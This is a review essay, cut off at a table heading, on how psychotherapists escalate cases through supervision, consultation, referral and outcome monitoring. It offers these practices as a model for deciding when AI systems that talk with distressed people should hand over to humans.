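# Clinical supervision and consultation as models for escalation from AI to humans

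## Supervision, consultation and referral in clinical practice

Psychotherapists regularly meet problems outside their training, and the profession has customs and rules for handling them. Trainees take the problem to a supervisor. Qualified therapists ask colleagues for advice, refer patients to specialists and, in a crisis, call an ambulance. Each of these is an escalation, which means any step that brings in someone with more competence or authority. Developers of AI systems that talk with people in distress must similarly decide when the system should bring in a human, and the clinical customs are an obvious precedent to study.

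Suppose a psychologist is treating a university student for anxiety, and the treatment is going reasonably well. In the seventh session, the student mentions that she skips lunch most days and, later, that she no longer eats with her housemates. The psychologist also notices that she has kept a thick coat on in a warm room. The psychologist has read about eating disorders but never treated one, and begins to suspect that the student has one. The suspicion may be wrong, since anxiety can reduce appetite and many students skip lunch. If it is right, the eating disorder may be more serious than the anxiety, because prolonged starvation can damage the heart.

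The psychologist could continue the treatment, ask the student directly about food and weight, and watch what happens. Or the psychologist could describe the case to a colleague who knows eating disorders and ask what to look for. This is consultation, in which the colleague gives advice but has no authority over the case, so the psychologist stays responsible for it. Supervision is a bigger commitment. The psychologist would keep treating the student, but a specialist would review the work as it went along and could overrule the psychologist. The psychologist could also share the care, continuing to treat the anxiety while a physician and an eating disorders clinic take on the rest. Referral means sending a patient to another practitioner or service for care the first cannot properly give, and the psychologist might then have no further part in the student's care. If the student collapses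 in the office or says she is going to kill herself that evening, the psychologist calls the emergency services before considering any of these options.

Under-escalation is a response weaker than the case warrants, including no response at all, and over-escalation is a response stronger than the case warrants. Over-escalation by referral is usually called over-referral. A student referred to a specialist clinic on a false suspicion may lose a therapist she had begun to trust, and she takes an appointment that somebody else needed. Researchers who study such decisions count both kinds of error. Sensitivity is the share of people needing escalation whom a test or judge flags, and specificity is the share of people not needing it whom the test or judge does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who need escalation.

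### Who has authority and who answers for the result

In the strict sense, clinical supervision is a continuing relationship in which a senior professional reviews a practitioner's cases and has authority over, and responsibility for, the work. Clinicians also use the term loosely, and experienced therapists who meet monthly to discuss cases may well call that supervision.

*Supervision Guidelines* (2020) shows most clearly how much authority a supervisor has. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards (ASPPB) produced it to help licensing boards in the United States and Canada write their own rules. It defines a supervisee as someone who provides psychological services under the "extended authority" of a licensed psychologist. Supervisors take on professional and legal responsibility for the trainee's work. They must know who the clients are and what services they receive,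 approve the trainee's notes, and explain in advance what to do in an emergency. They must step in, or stop the trainee's work entirely, whenever a client's safety requires it. They must also be reachable whenever the trainee is seeing clients, or find a qualified stand-in.

A court may hold supervisors liable for a trainee's mistakes (vicarious liability) as well as their own (direct liability). ASPPB also recognizes limits to a supervisor's own expertise. If a trainee's client has needs beyond those limits, the supervisor may delegate that part of the supervision to another licensed professional who has the expertise.

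The observation requirement looks weak compared with the others. Supervisors must personally observe at least one session, live or recorded, in each period of supervision. ASPPB encourages them to listen to more, but a supervisor who does only the minimum will know most cases through the trainee's account.

Consultation involves almost none of this. The colleague the psychologist asks about the student may never learn the student's name, cannot order the psychologist to do anything, and will probably not find out what happened next. The psychologist is free to ignore the advice, and a decision to follow it is still the psychologist's own, even if it turns out badly.

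So the student's prospects depend partly on who is treating her. If her therapist is a trainee, the supervisor makes the final decision about the suspected eating disorder, and the main risk is that the trainee won't think to mention the skipped lunches and the coat. If her therapist is licensed, the therapist decides, and quite possibly nobody else will ever ask about it.

Supervision has three functions, often called normative, formative and restorative. The normative function is quality control, in which the supervisor checks that the student is getting safe and adequate treatment. The formative function is developing competence, so that the trainee learns to ask about eating earlier the next time. The restorative function is supporting effective practice, which includes helping the trainee cope with the strain of the work well enough to keep doing it properly. These functions can conflict,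 because trainees know that the person who reassures them after a bad session also judges whether they should enter the profession. How far supervision achieves any of the three is an empirical question that its place in the rules does not answer.

The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, has had guidelines on supervision since 2014 and approved a revised version in August 2025 (APA, 2025). The revised version's six domains are the supervisor's competence, attention to culture, the relationship with the trainee, teaching methods, how to deal with trainees who fall short, and ethical and legal requirements. The guidelines are based on the premise that supervision is a separate professional skill that needs dedicated training. ASPPB takes the same view and warns that years of experience as a supervisor do not guarantee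 competence, but it accepts just nine hours of approved continuing education as sufficient training.

APA's revised guidelines concern the supervision of students. Many professional bodies also require therapists to have supervision after they qualify, but for American psychologists this requirement largely ends once they are licensed. Alexander (2018), in *Knowing What You Don't Know*, contrasts students, whose supervisors and teachers monitor them, with practising psychologists, who often have no such oversight. Alexander suggests that peer consultation can do some of the work of supervision. That seems right, but consultation starts only when a psychologist senses a problem, and Alexander also notes that people find it hard to identify their own blind spots. Colleagues can't be relied on to speak up either, since many psychologists have told researchers that they are reluctant to intervene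 when they see another psychologist struggling. Some programmes for helping such colleagues have closed, partly because psychologists feared that asking for help would mark them as incompetent.

### The ethics code in force

The remaining constraint on licensed psychologists is the ethics code, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). It binds APA's members, and licensing boards and other bodies can adopt it and impose their own penalties. Under Standard 2.01, psychologists may work only within the boundaries of their competence, which must come from education, training, supervised experience, consultation, study or professional experience. A psychologist who wants to move into a new area must first do some of these things.

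The standard clearly allows the psychologist to treat the student's anxiety, but taking on an established eating disorder with no preparation is a violation unless one of the exceptions applies. If the psychologist only suspects an eating disorder, the answer depends almost entirely on what is "reasonable". APA defines this as what psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances would generally judge right, given what the psychologist knew or should have known. A psychologist who never asked about food therefore cannot rely on ignorance if most colleagues would have asked.

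APA allows exceptions to the limit on competence so that people are not left without care. If the student lived in a remote town with no eating disorders service, a psychologist with closely related training or experience could treat her, so long as the psychologist made a reasonable effort to acquire the missing competence through study, training or consultation. In an emergency, Standard 2.02 allows psychologists to provide services for which they have no training when no other help is available. They must stop once the emergency is over or suitable help becomes available.

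Under Standard 4.06, when consulting a colleague, the psychologist may not reveal anything that could reasonably lead the colleague to identify the student, unless the student has agreed beforehand or there is no way to avoid it. The psychologist may also share only as much as the consultation needs. These limits seldom cause much difficulty, because a description such as "a student in her twenties who has stopped eating with other people" is enough for a useful conversation. Referrals and emergency calls usually require a name. The psychologist would normally get the student's consent, but may disclose without it where the law permits, for instance to protect her from harm or to provide services she needs.

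If the student begins treatment elsewhere and keeps seeing the psychologist, Standard 3.09 calls for the professionals to cooperate where appropriate. If treatment ends, Standard 10.10 applies. It requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the patient no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit, or is being harmed by it. Before ending it, they counsel the patient about the ending and suggest other practitioners as appropriate, unless the patient's own actions or an insurer's make this impossible. This duty is fairly light, since it doesn't require the psychologist to introduce the student directly to the next practitioner (what clinicians call a warm handoff) or to find out whether she ever saw one.

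The APA code's most general statement about escalation is that psychologists consult, refer and cooperate to the extent that their patients' interests require. This statement is in the code's General Principles, which APA describes as aspirational and says cannot be grounds for sanctions. The enforceable standards mention consultation and referral only in particular situations, such as when psychologists have personal problems of their own or when understanding a patient's culture, language or disability is essential to the work.

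### The draft revision

A task force has been rewriting the code, and its December 2024 draft, APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), closes part of that gap. Standard 1.01(a) would require psychologists to know the limits of their competence as well as stay within them. Under Standard 1.01(g), psychologists who lack a necessary competence would have to refer the patient, obtain the education, training or supervision they need, seek consultation, or combine these. This duty would be enforceable and would apply to any kind of case. It would not specify which option fits the student, though, and on a literal reading a single telephone call to a colleague might satisfy it. The draft keeps the exception for places where no one else is available. It also keeps the exception for emergencies, in Standard 1.01(h), and adds promoting access to care and continuity of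 care as reasons for it.

Draft Standard 1.04 makes a small change to the wording of the rule on delegation that would probably have a larger effect. At present, psychologists who delegate work must take reasonable steps to hand over only what the other person can do competently, and to see that the person does it competently. The draft would require them to "actively supervise, monitor, and review" the work as appropriate. A supervisor who waits for trainees to raise problems could argue that this meets the current rule, but that would be harder to argue under the draft.

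The current code requires psychologists to make continuing efforts to maintain their competence. If personal problems may interfere with their work, they must take measures such as getting consultation, and decide whether to limit or suspend that work. Draft Standard 1.05, on self-assessment, would add a routine duty of self-reflection that draws on feedback from others, including through peer consultation. This partly addresses Alexander's worry about blind spots, since psychologists would seek feedback even when they didn't suspect a problem. APA would also require that patients of trainees receive the supervisor's contact details, rather than only the name, and would make psychologists responsible for the content of any professional work in which they use AI.

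None of this is in force yet, so the 2017 code still applies. The APA Ethics Code Task Force (2025) announced in August that it had received more than 2,650 comments on the draft, expected to finish reviewing them by early 2026, and would probably then release a new draft for public comment. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for its August 2026 convention, still included a session on the "current draft". In October, APA (2026) was inviting comments on its portal about a resolution on child maltreatment, but not about a new ethics code.

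### From trainees to AI systems

An AI system that talks with patients is in something like a trainee's position: it can do part of the work, and someone more competent has to take over the rest. Clinical practice is proposed as a model mainly because it has rules for dividing work this way and a range of responses between carrying on and calling an ambulance. Neither a trainee nor an AI system has a licence, but a trainee works under the licence of a supervisor whose name the patient knows, and both of them can lose a career over a bad decision. An AI system has no personal liability, even if the company that runs it can be sued, and it has no named supervisor unless somebody appoints one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy* (Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues, 2026), a work group of psychotherapists similarly holds that accountability has to stay with humans, because a model may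 have every word that a patient has spoken and still have "nothing at stake in what happens next".

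## How therapists find out that a case is going wrong

A licensed therapist usually consults a colleague or refers a patient after noticing that something is wrong. The evidence suggests that therapists mostly don't know when their patients get worse, and that a five-minute patient questionnaire detects it considerably better. Most therapists are nevertheless confident that they would notice. *Do we know when our clients get worse* (Hatfield et al., 2010) reports "I know when my clients are worse" as a common reply to questions on the subject.

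### What therapists predict

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions with those of a statistical formula. Lambert (2015) later described the method in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*. For three weeks, 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals recorded after every session whether they expected the client to finish treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients usually get worse and which questionnaire would be used to measure deterioration, but they could not see their clients' scores. The predictions had no consequences for the clients, so the therapists had no reason to withhold pessimistic ones.

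The therapists expected three of their 550 clients to deteriorate, and 40 did. Only one of the three predictions was right, and a trainee made it, so the experienced therapists identified none of the clients who got worse. The group's sensitivity was 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Its specificity was above 99% because the therapists rarely predicted deterioration. Picking 8% of the clients at random would have caught about three of the 40.

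Several later papers, including Lambert's, misprint three out of 550 as 0.01%. The correct figure is about 0.5%, still far below the 7% who actually deteriorated.

Accounts of how well the formula did also differ. Lambert reports that it identified 36 of the 40 patients who deteriorated, while according to the original abstract it identified all of them by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session. Either result is far better than the therapists', but the formula had the advantage of using earlier scores on the questionnaire that defined the outcome. It also raised false alarms. According to *Using Early Change to Predict Outcome in Cognitive Behaviour Therapy*, evaluations of this questionnaire's predictions found a sensitivity of 88%, with 80% of all patients classified correctly. If 8% of patients deteriorate, those figures imply only about one warning in four is right.

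### Why self-assessment fails

Therapists seem to overrate their own work. Probst, Humer and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance*, asked 229 Austrian psychotherapists to compare the quality of their sessions with that of all other Austrian therapists of similar experience. On a scale where 50 meant average and 100 meant best, the mean rating was 79, and nobody gave a rating below 50. The therapists estimated that 1.6% of their own patients deteriorate, whereas the usual figure in clinical trials is 5% to 10%.

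Probst and colleagues had no data on the patients, so they could not rule out that unusually good therapists had volunteered. The volunteers would have to be remarkably good to explain the result, though, and an earlier American survey found a very similar average. A therapist who believes that only one patient in 60 gets worse will probably see a patient's bad month as temporary, not as a sign that the case is going wrong.

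*Self-reflection on competence* (Banner, Rock and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 Australian psychologists about how they judged their own competence. One cited the fact that clients "keep coming", and others relied on clients telling them that the sessions had helped. This evidence leaves out clients who got worse and left, and Lambert cites research in which clients deliberately hid their negative reactions from the therapist. Another psychologist took their willingness to accept complex cases that colleagues avoided as a sign of strength, but it could just as well be a sign of overconfidence.

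Several of the psychologists said that "you don't know what you don't know". One, for example, had entered her master's course thinking she was good at assessment, and would have rated herself 5 out of 7 at the time. She had since learned a great deal but would still give herself a 5, because her standard had risen along with her skill. She would now rate her earlier self lower. Others found the exercise uncomfortable, and one admitted, "I don't want to be lower." Twelve interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that conscientious people can misjudge themselves.

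Even a therapist without vanity would struggle to predict which cases will go wrong. To judge whether a patient is doing badly by the fourth session, the therapist needs to know how patients who started out equally ill were usually doing by then. Nobody can remember hundreds of such cases, but a computer can store them.

### How outcome monitoring works

Outcome monitoring means measuring a patient's symptoms at regular intervals and showing the results to the therapist. The patient usually fills in a questionnaire just before each session. The Hannan study used the OQ-45, which has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships and daily functioning. Total scores range from 0 to 180, and higher scores mean more distress. Scores of 64 and above are typical of patients rather than the general population. Researchers call a change of 14 points or more "reliable change" because measurement error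 is unlikely to explain it.

Software then compares the score with an expected course, which is a curve that researchers fit to the session-by-session scores of earlier patients who began with similar scores. Researchers also set a boundary above the curve. If a patient's score crosses it, the therapist receives a not-on-track signal, an automatic warning that the patient is doing worse than similar patients usually do at the same point in treatment.

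Suppose a man starts therapy for depression in an English clinic that uses the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression measure scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests major depression, and a change of six points counts as reliable. The man and the numbers in the table are invented.

| Session | Average for earlier patients who started at 16 | Boundary | The man's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | none | 16 |
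| 2 | 14 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 13 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 12 | 17 | 19 |

The signal appears at the fourth session, when his score of 19 passes the boundary of 17. He is only three points worse than when he started, and his score would have to reach 22 for the deterioration to count as reliable. The warning comes early because most patients like him have improved by the fourth session.

His therapist shows him the graph and asks what has been getting in the way. He says that his employer has cut his hours and that he stopped doing the exercises between sessions because they seemed pointless. The therapist discusses his case with the supervisor before the other cases, and they agree on smaller exercises and some practical help with money. By the tenth session he scores 9, which is below the threshold for depression and a reliable improvement from 16. If he had stayed at 19, the therapist would have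 had good reason to move him to a more intensive treatment.

Some systems include tools that help the therapist work out what is wrong. In the OQ-45 system, a patient who is not on track answers 40 more questions about the relationship with the therapist, motivation, social support and recent life events. The therapist then gets a list of the worrying answers, a decision tree and suggestions. Lambert describes a therapist whose patient, a student about to marry, kept asking his opinion of wedding gowns. The therapist thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. Then she went off track, and her answers pointed to a lack of social support. He realized that her parents disapproved of the match and that whenever she asked her mother for advice, her mother tried to make her doubt it, so he suggested a joint session with them.

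A questionnaire can only pick up what it asks about. The GAD-7, the anxiety questionnaire usually paired with the PHQ-9, has no question about eating. The anxious student whose psychologist suspects an eating disorder could therefore appear to be improving on it while she is starving. In *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy*, McAleavey, de Jong and colleagues (2024) cite a study in which 95% of patients had been in therapy for at least one problem that the measure did not cover. They add that some patients alter their answers to influence the treatment or the impression they make.

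Regular assessment can also reveal problems that therapy has missed. In *The use of borderline personality disorder severity index-iv feedback*, De Wilde Brand, Clarke and Arntz (2022) interviewed a patient who had never talked with his therapist about his self-injury. The therapist learned of it from a routine assessment.

### Whether it helps patients

The benefit of monitoring is small on average. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the existing meta-analyses. The most comprehensive one pooled 58 studies and found an effect on symptoms of d = 0.15 for all patients and d = 0.17 for those not on track, where d is the difference between the average outcomes with and without monitoring, divided by the standard deviation. PHQ-9 scores at the end of treatment have a standard deviation of about 7, so 0.15 is roughly one point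 out of 27. When the therapist also had support tools, the effect for patients not on track was between 0.35 and 0.49, or about three points.

Lambert reports a much larger effect. In a pooled analysis of six trials from his own laboratory, monitoring with support tools cut the deterioration rate among patients who were not on track from 20.1% to 5.5%. But five of the six trials took place at a single university counselling centre, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, so the later and broader estimates are more reliable.

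The evidence for even these small effects is fairly weak. De Jong and colleagues point out that many trials were too small to detect effects of this size. Most also used the same questionnaire to guide the treatment and to judge the result, so patients who knew that their therapist was watching their scores might have reported better ones. A review for Cochrane, an organisation known for strict standards of evidence, found too little evidence to support monitoring at all. Taken together, the trials still seem most likely to reflect a small real benefit, and one large trial supports this.

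*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) reports that trial, which included 77 therapists and 2,233 patients in eight National Health Service organisations in England. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of the therapists to receive not-on-track signals. These therapists also had six and a half hours of training in how to discuss each signal with the patient, give the case priority in supervision, make a plan and use the graph to check whether it was working. The other 38 already had regular supervision and graphs of their patients' scores, but no expected course and no signals.

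Across all patients, average symptoms at the end of treatment did not differ significantly between the groups. Among patients not on track, those whose therapists received signals finished with somewhat milder depression (d = 0.23) and anxiety (d = 0.19). The clearest gain was that fewer of them deteriorated, 6.5% against 11.1% in the control group. The signals therefore prevented about one deterioration for every 20 patients who had one. Treatment took no longer, and patients who were on track did no worse because of the extra attention others received.

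The control group also shows how often the signal is wrong, because its therapists never saw the signals and so could not act on them. The software classed 610 of the 1,057 control patients as not on track, and 68 of them deteriorated, compared with eight of the other 447. The signal's sensitivity was therefore 89%, but only 11% of the patients it flagged deteriorated, and more than half reliably improved. One reason is that the boundary was the top of an 80% prediction interval, which about a tenth of ordinary patients will exceed at any session, and each patient had many chances to cross it over several sessions and two questionnaires. Such an unreliable warning would be a poor reason to refer someone, but it is a good enough reason to talk to the patient and spend ten minutes with a supervisor.

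### Signals without guidance

Delgadillo and colleagues gave therapists the signals and the training together, so their trial cannot separate the effects of the two. They also had no data on how often therapists took these cases to a supervisor. Other studies suggest that the guidance matters. De Jong and colleagues describe recent work in which signals alone brought no benefit, and they warn that a signal can be demoralizing when nobody explains how to solve the problem behind it. Some studies of inpatients with personality disorders and people with severe mood disorders found signs of harm. Those patients were also unusually ill, so the missing guidance may not fully explain the results.

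Therapists may also see the results and carry on as before. The ten therapists whom de Wilde Brand and colleagues interviewed did not always use the results to adjust treatment. Therapists may continue a treatment that isn't working because they don't want to disappoint the patient or admit that it has failed. Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018) observe in *Negative effects in psychotherapy* that some therapists distrust the monitoring because managers could use the scores to compare or blame them.

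Signals can still change a therapist's expectations. In a trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, therapists estimated each client's chance of improvement at the first, fifth and tenth sessions. Therapists without feedback were too optimistic throughout. Those who received signals and support tools had lowered their expectations by the tenth session, even though their clients were doing better.

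### Matching patients to therapists

A clinic can also use outcome records before treatment begins, to match patients with therapists. Referrers and patients often choose from directories in which therapists list their own specialities, but research has found such self-assessments unreliable. In *Effect of Matching Therapists to Patients vs Assignment as Usual*, Constantino, Boswell and colleagues (2021) tested an alternative with 48 therapists and 218 patients at six clinics in Cleveland, Ohio. They used the results of at least 15 earlier patients per therapist to class each therapist as effective, neutral or ineffective in each of 12 problem areas, such as depression, sleep and substance misuse. They then randomly assigned patients either to a therapist with a suitable record or to one chosen in the usual way. Neither patients nor therapists knew which method had been used.

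Matched patients improved more over periods of up to 16 weeks, with d = 0.75 for overall impairment and 0.50 for general distress. These effects are several times larger than those of monitoring, but they come from one trial in one network. For 59% of the matched patients, the match meant only that the therapist had no measured weakness in any area. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from avoiding therapists with a poor record. McAleavey and colleagues also cite a study in which effective therapists were effective with every kind of problem, which would limit the benefit of matching by problem.

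In *Therapist-Level Moderators of Patient-Therapist Match Effectiveness in Community Psychotherapy*, Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2024) looked again at 40 of the therapists to see which gained most from matching. On average, the therapists had overrated themselves in about six of the 12 areas, but overrating made no detectable difference to the benefit of matching. The sample was small, and intake staff rather than therapists had assigned the patients, so overconfident therapists had little chance to pick unsuitable cases.

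Therapists with at least one strength and one weakness had better results on general distress with matched patients, by 1.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.13 for the other therapists. The same pattern did not appear for overall impairment.

In a separate study that McAleavey and colleagues describe, patients of therapists who consistently overrated themselves had worse outcomes than patients of therapists who judged themselves more accurately. If matching helps both kinds of therapist equally, a clinic could protect these patients without first persuading the therapists that they are overconfident.

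## What supervisors see and what supervision achieves

A second person who reviews a case might catch a patient's decline that the therapist has missed. A supervisor has the experience to do this and, with a trainee, the authority to act. But supervisors usually learn about a case from the therapist whose judgement they are supposed to check. Cook, Welfare and Jones cite a study in which American counsellors working towards a licence relied on their own accounts 80% of the time in supervision, and used recordings, live supervision and direct observation about 10% of the time each.

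Suppose a trainee is treating the anxious student who has been skipping lunch. The supervisor will hear about a possible eating disorder only if the trainee noticed the skipped meals and the thick coat, remembers them a few days later, thinks they matter and is willing to bring them up. A trainee who feels foolish for missing the signs in six earlier sessions might prefer to talk about the anxiety.

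### What trainees leave out

The best-known study of what trainees withhold from their supervisors is a 1996 survey by Ladany and colleagues, mainly of doctoral students in psychology. More than 97% of respondents had withheld something, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. *Contributory Factors to Self‐Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) puts the average at about eight items over 15 supervision sessions. Supervision exists largely to catch clinical mistakes, but the same paper reports that 44% of the trainees had hidden some, such as forgetting to follow up a referral or leaving a risk assessment incomplete.

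Mehr and colleagues asked 204 trainees in 2010 about only their most recent supervision session, and 84% had withheld something. Few of them had lied or refused to answer. Žvelc and Žvelc (2021) report in *Supervisees' experience of non-disclosure in psychotherapy supervision* that in 83% of cases, neither the trainee nor the supervisor had mentioned the withheld topic.

Žvelc and Žvelc's own study found a much lower rate. 50 Slovenian supervisees filled in a questionnaire straight after supervision, and they reported withholding something in only 21% of the sessions. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Mehr and colleagues had listed six kinds of withheld information with examples, which would remind people of small omissions, whereas Žvelc and Žvelc asked a single yes-or-no question. Supervisors had also chosen which supervisees to invite, and they may have chosen people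 they got on with. Even at the lower rate, a trainee would have a 97% chance of withholding something at least once in 15 sessions, if each session were independent of the others.

Supervisors seem to hear about mistakes more often than about complaints. Cook and colleagues asked 107 graduated but not yet fully licensed counsellors about 30 kinds of information. They found that 95% had withheld something, but this counts anyone who held back any part of a single item, so it could easily include people who were fairly open. The answers to individual items are more useful. Of the 103 counsellors who had made a clinical mistake, 71 had told their supervisor everything about it, 31 had told part of it and one had said nothing. Of the 44 who had doubted their supervisor's competence, only two had said so fully, and 18 had said nothing. Only about one in ten of the counsellors who received the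 survey sent back a usable answer, and those with the most to hide may be missing from the results.

Trainees' reluctance to share their opinions of a supervisor can lead them to withhold information that matters to patients. *Predoctoral Interns' Nondisclosure in Supervision* (Hess, Knox and colleagues, 2008) reports interviews with 14 psychology interns near the end of their training. One of them, called Alex in the paper, had tried to discuss her difficult feelings about clients, but her supervisor had dismissed the subject. She stopped raising it, kept quiet about one client's derogatory remarks and became cautious about which clients she presented. "I shut down and just went through the motions," she said. Her supervisor may well have thought things were going smoothly. Most of the interns believed withholding information had made them less helpful to their clients.

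### What helps trainees speak up

Eight of the interns had a good relationship with their supervisor, and the things they withheld were mostly clinical. One liked a client so much that he wished they could be friends, and feared his supervisor would think he had "boundary problems". These interns typically said they might have talked if the supervisor had asked about the incident or described a similar experience. The six interns in poor relationships typically said nothing would have helped, or that they didn't know what would. Both groups worried about their evaluations, but those in poor relationships also feared the supervisor's power over them, and had often tried to speak up before without success.

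Surveys also link disclosure to the relationship between trainee and supervisor. For *Factors Influencing Trainee Willingness to Disclose in Supervision*, Mehr, Ladany and Caskie surveyed 201 doctoral students about the supervisory alliance, meaning the emotional bond between trainee and supervisor and their agreement on the goals and tasks of supervision. Students who reported a stronger alliance were more willing to disclose (a standardized coefficient of 0.46). Anxiety had no clear effect of its own. Because the students were surveyed only once, the results can't show whether a good alliance makes trainees more open or openness improves the alliance. Mehr and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether trainees who say they disclose a lot actually do.

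Apostol and colleagues combined eight qualitative studies and found that trainees judge how receptive a supervisor is before deciding what to say. A rigid, authoritarian style discouraged them, as did supervisors who were reluctant to talk about their own experiences. It also mattered whether the supervisor was the trainee's manager.

A good relationship takes months to build, but a supervisor can start asking more specific questions right away. Asking the student's therapist "Is there anything about her health or eating that has bothered you?" will probably bring out more than "How are your cases going?" Specific questions would help most with passive withholding, where the subject never comes up.

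### Accounts that are wrong by accident

Therapists who withhold nothing can still describe a session inaccurately. Marino, Porter and colleagues (2026) compared therapists' reports with recordings in *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy*. Eighteen therapists at a community clinic in New York submitted recordings of 165 sessions with adolescents and their families. After each session, the therapists rated from 0 to 4 how extensively they had used each of seven family therapy techniques, and trained observers later rated the recordings on the same scale.

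Therapists and observers agreed well on the total score (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a supervisor could have relied on the therapists to report roughly how much family therapy was going on. But agreement on most individual techniques was only fair or poor. Therapists rated their exploration of underlying family themes, such as trust and loyalty, much higher than observers did (2.66 against 1.70). They rated their work on family communication lower than observers did (2.62 against 3.21), so a tendency to overrate themselves can't fully explain the disagreement. Their total scores were clearly higher than the observers' only for sessions with one person. Marino and colleagues suggest that therapists may have rated what they intended to do. Observers can't see intentions, so some of the disagreement may come from what the observers missed.

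The therapists had three hours of training in the rating scale, filled it in immediately after the session and chose which sessions to submit. A trainee describing five clients from memory at the end of the week will probably do worse. But the study concerned techniques, and a therapist who is vague about techniques may still remember clearly that a patient mentioned suicide.

### Recordings and live supervision

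Recording the sessions would help, since a supervisor who watches the student's seventh session can see the coat, but supervisors don't have time to watch everything. A trainee with 12 clients produces about 12 hours of recordings a week, and a supervisor may have one hour to discuss all of them. Somebody has to pick what to watch, and if the trainee picks, the supervisor is again relying on the trainee's judgement. Clinicians who review an AI system's conversations may have complete transcripts, but they face the same shortage of time.

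Listening to recorded sessions also takes time away from discussion. In one trial, patients whose therapists received case consultation that included listening to recordings improved about as much in their symptoms as patients whose therapists had no consultation. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, report that the trial's researchers suggested the recordings had left too little time to talk about the cases.

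In live supervision, the supervisor watches the session as it happens. It is the only method that lets a supervisor correct a mistake before the patient goes home. In one version, known as "bug in the eye", the supervisor types short prompts onto a screen that only the therapist can see. If a patient said that she wasn't hungry these days, the supervisor could type "ask what she ate yesterday".

It is less clear that live prompts make therapists better in general. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* (Kühne, Maas and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 trial by Weck and colleagues that compared on-screen prompts with video-based supervision after the session. Therapists who received prompts showed more competence and had better relationships with their patients, but the differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. Patients' outcomes did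 not differ significantly either. Some participants reported split attention and stress.

In another trial, supervisors coached addiction counsellors through an earpiece. According to Kühne and colleagues, live coaching produced more skill than supervision from tapes, and supervision from tapes produced more than no supervision. Schreyer and colleagues, describing the same trial, report no difference between live and tape-based supervision. Live supervision takes an hour of a supervisor's time for every hour of therapy, so most clinics could provide it only for beginners or for sessions they already expect to be difficult.

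### Letting the supervisor pick the cases

A supervisor can cover far more patients by looking at a line of data about each one. Outcome monitoring supplies the data, but usually the therapist receives any warning and decides whether to mention it to the supervisor. In collaborative care for depression, a psychiatrist also sees the data. A care manager, often a nurse, follows the depressed patients of a primary care practice, contacts them regularly and enters their symptom scores in a register. Each week, the care manager and the psychiatrist go through the register together, concentrating on patients who are new or not improving. The psychiatrist recommends changes, such as a higher dose of an antidepressant or a course of therapy, and the patient's own doctor decides whether to make them.

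The psychiatrist therefore supervises the care manager and acts as a consultant to the doctor, who stays responsible for the patient. The psychiatrist never meets most of the patients, but a patient whose score has been stuck at 17 for two months will come up for discussion even if the care manager has got used to the score or would prefer to talk about another patient.

The trial evidence for collaborative care is strong. *Collaborative Care Management of Late-Life Depression in the Primary Care Setting* (Unützer, Katon and colleagues, 2002) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,801 depressed patients aged 60 or over, at 18 American clinics, to collaborative care or usual care. After a year, symptoms had fallen by at least half in 45% of the collaborative care patients and 19% of the others. *Collaborative care for depression and anxiety problems* (Archer, Bower and colleagues, 2012),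 a Cochrane review of 79 trials with more than 24,000 patients, found an average benefit for depression of about a third of a standard deviation over the first six months.

These trials tested collaborative care as a whole, so they don't show whether the register review contributed a lot or hardly anything. Patients in collaborative care also got a care manager who telephoned them, closer attention to their medication and often a brief talking therapy, while many patients in usual care got little treatment.

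Two small psychotherapy trials that Kühne and colleagues review come closer to isolating the effect of what supervisors see, and their results are discouraging. One, with 138 patients, compared ordinary supervision with supervision where both therapist and supervisor received the patients' scores. Therapists who received scores were more satisfied with their supervision, but their patients did no better. In the other, all the therapists received scores, and one group's supervisors did too, along with alerts when a patient got worse. Patients in the group without alerts finished less distressed, but they also had more sessions, and so many patients and therapists dropped out that the result means little.

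Supervisor-led case selection is still a sensible design, because it directly addresses therapists' failure to notice or mention the cases that are going badly. But evidence that it helps when added to ordinary psychotherapy is lacking. A register also misses whatever its questionnaires miss, so nobody would discuss the student while her anxiety scores were improving.

### Consulting as a team

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which the American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed for people who repeatedly harm themselves or attempt suicide, requires its therapists to meet every week as a team for peer consultation. Linehan made the meeting part of the treatment because she thought therapists with such patients tended to burn out or drift from the method without support. Team members help one another keep to the method, and each therapist remains responsible for his or her own patients.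 They also agree at the outset that all therapists are fallible, so that nobody has to defend a perfect record.

Licensed therapists usually call a colleague when they are worried, but this team meets whether or not anybody has sensed a problem. Its members are also equals, who don't normally decide whether a colleague gets a licence. In the 1996 survey, trainees had often told peers or friends in the field about negative feelings they hid from their supervisors, so they may find it easier to be frank with equals. The team still depends on what each therapist chooses to report. Trials have found that DBT reduces self-harm, but they have mostly tested the complete treatment, so nobody knows how much the team adds.

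### Whether supervision works

Schreyer and colleagues describe their meta-analysis of supervision's effectiveness as the first to pool controlled trials. They found 32 studies with 1,614 supervisees and could pool 13 of the studies. The table gives their results as Hedges' g, which is the d of the monitoring trials corrected for small samples, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. For symptoms, a negative number means that patients did better when their therapists received the supervision under study.

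| Outcome | All comparisons | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
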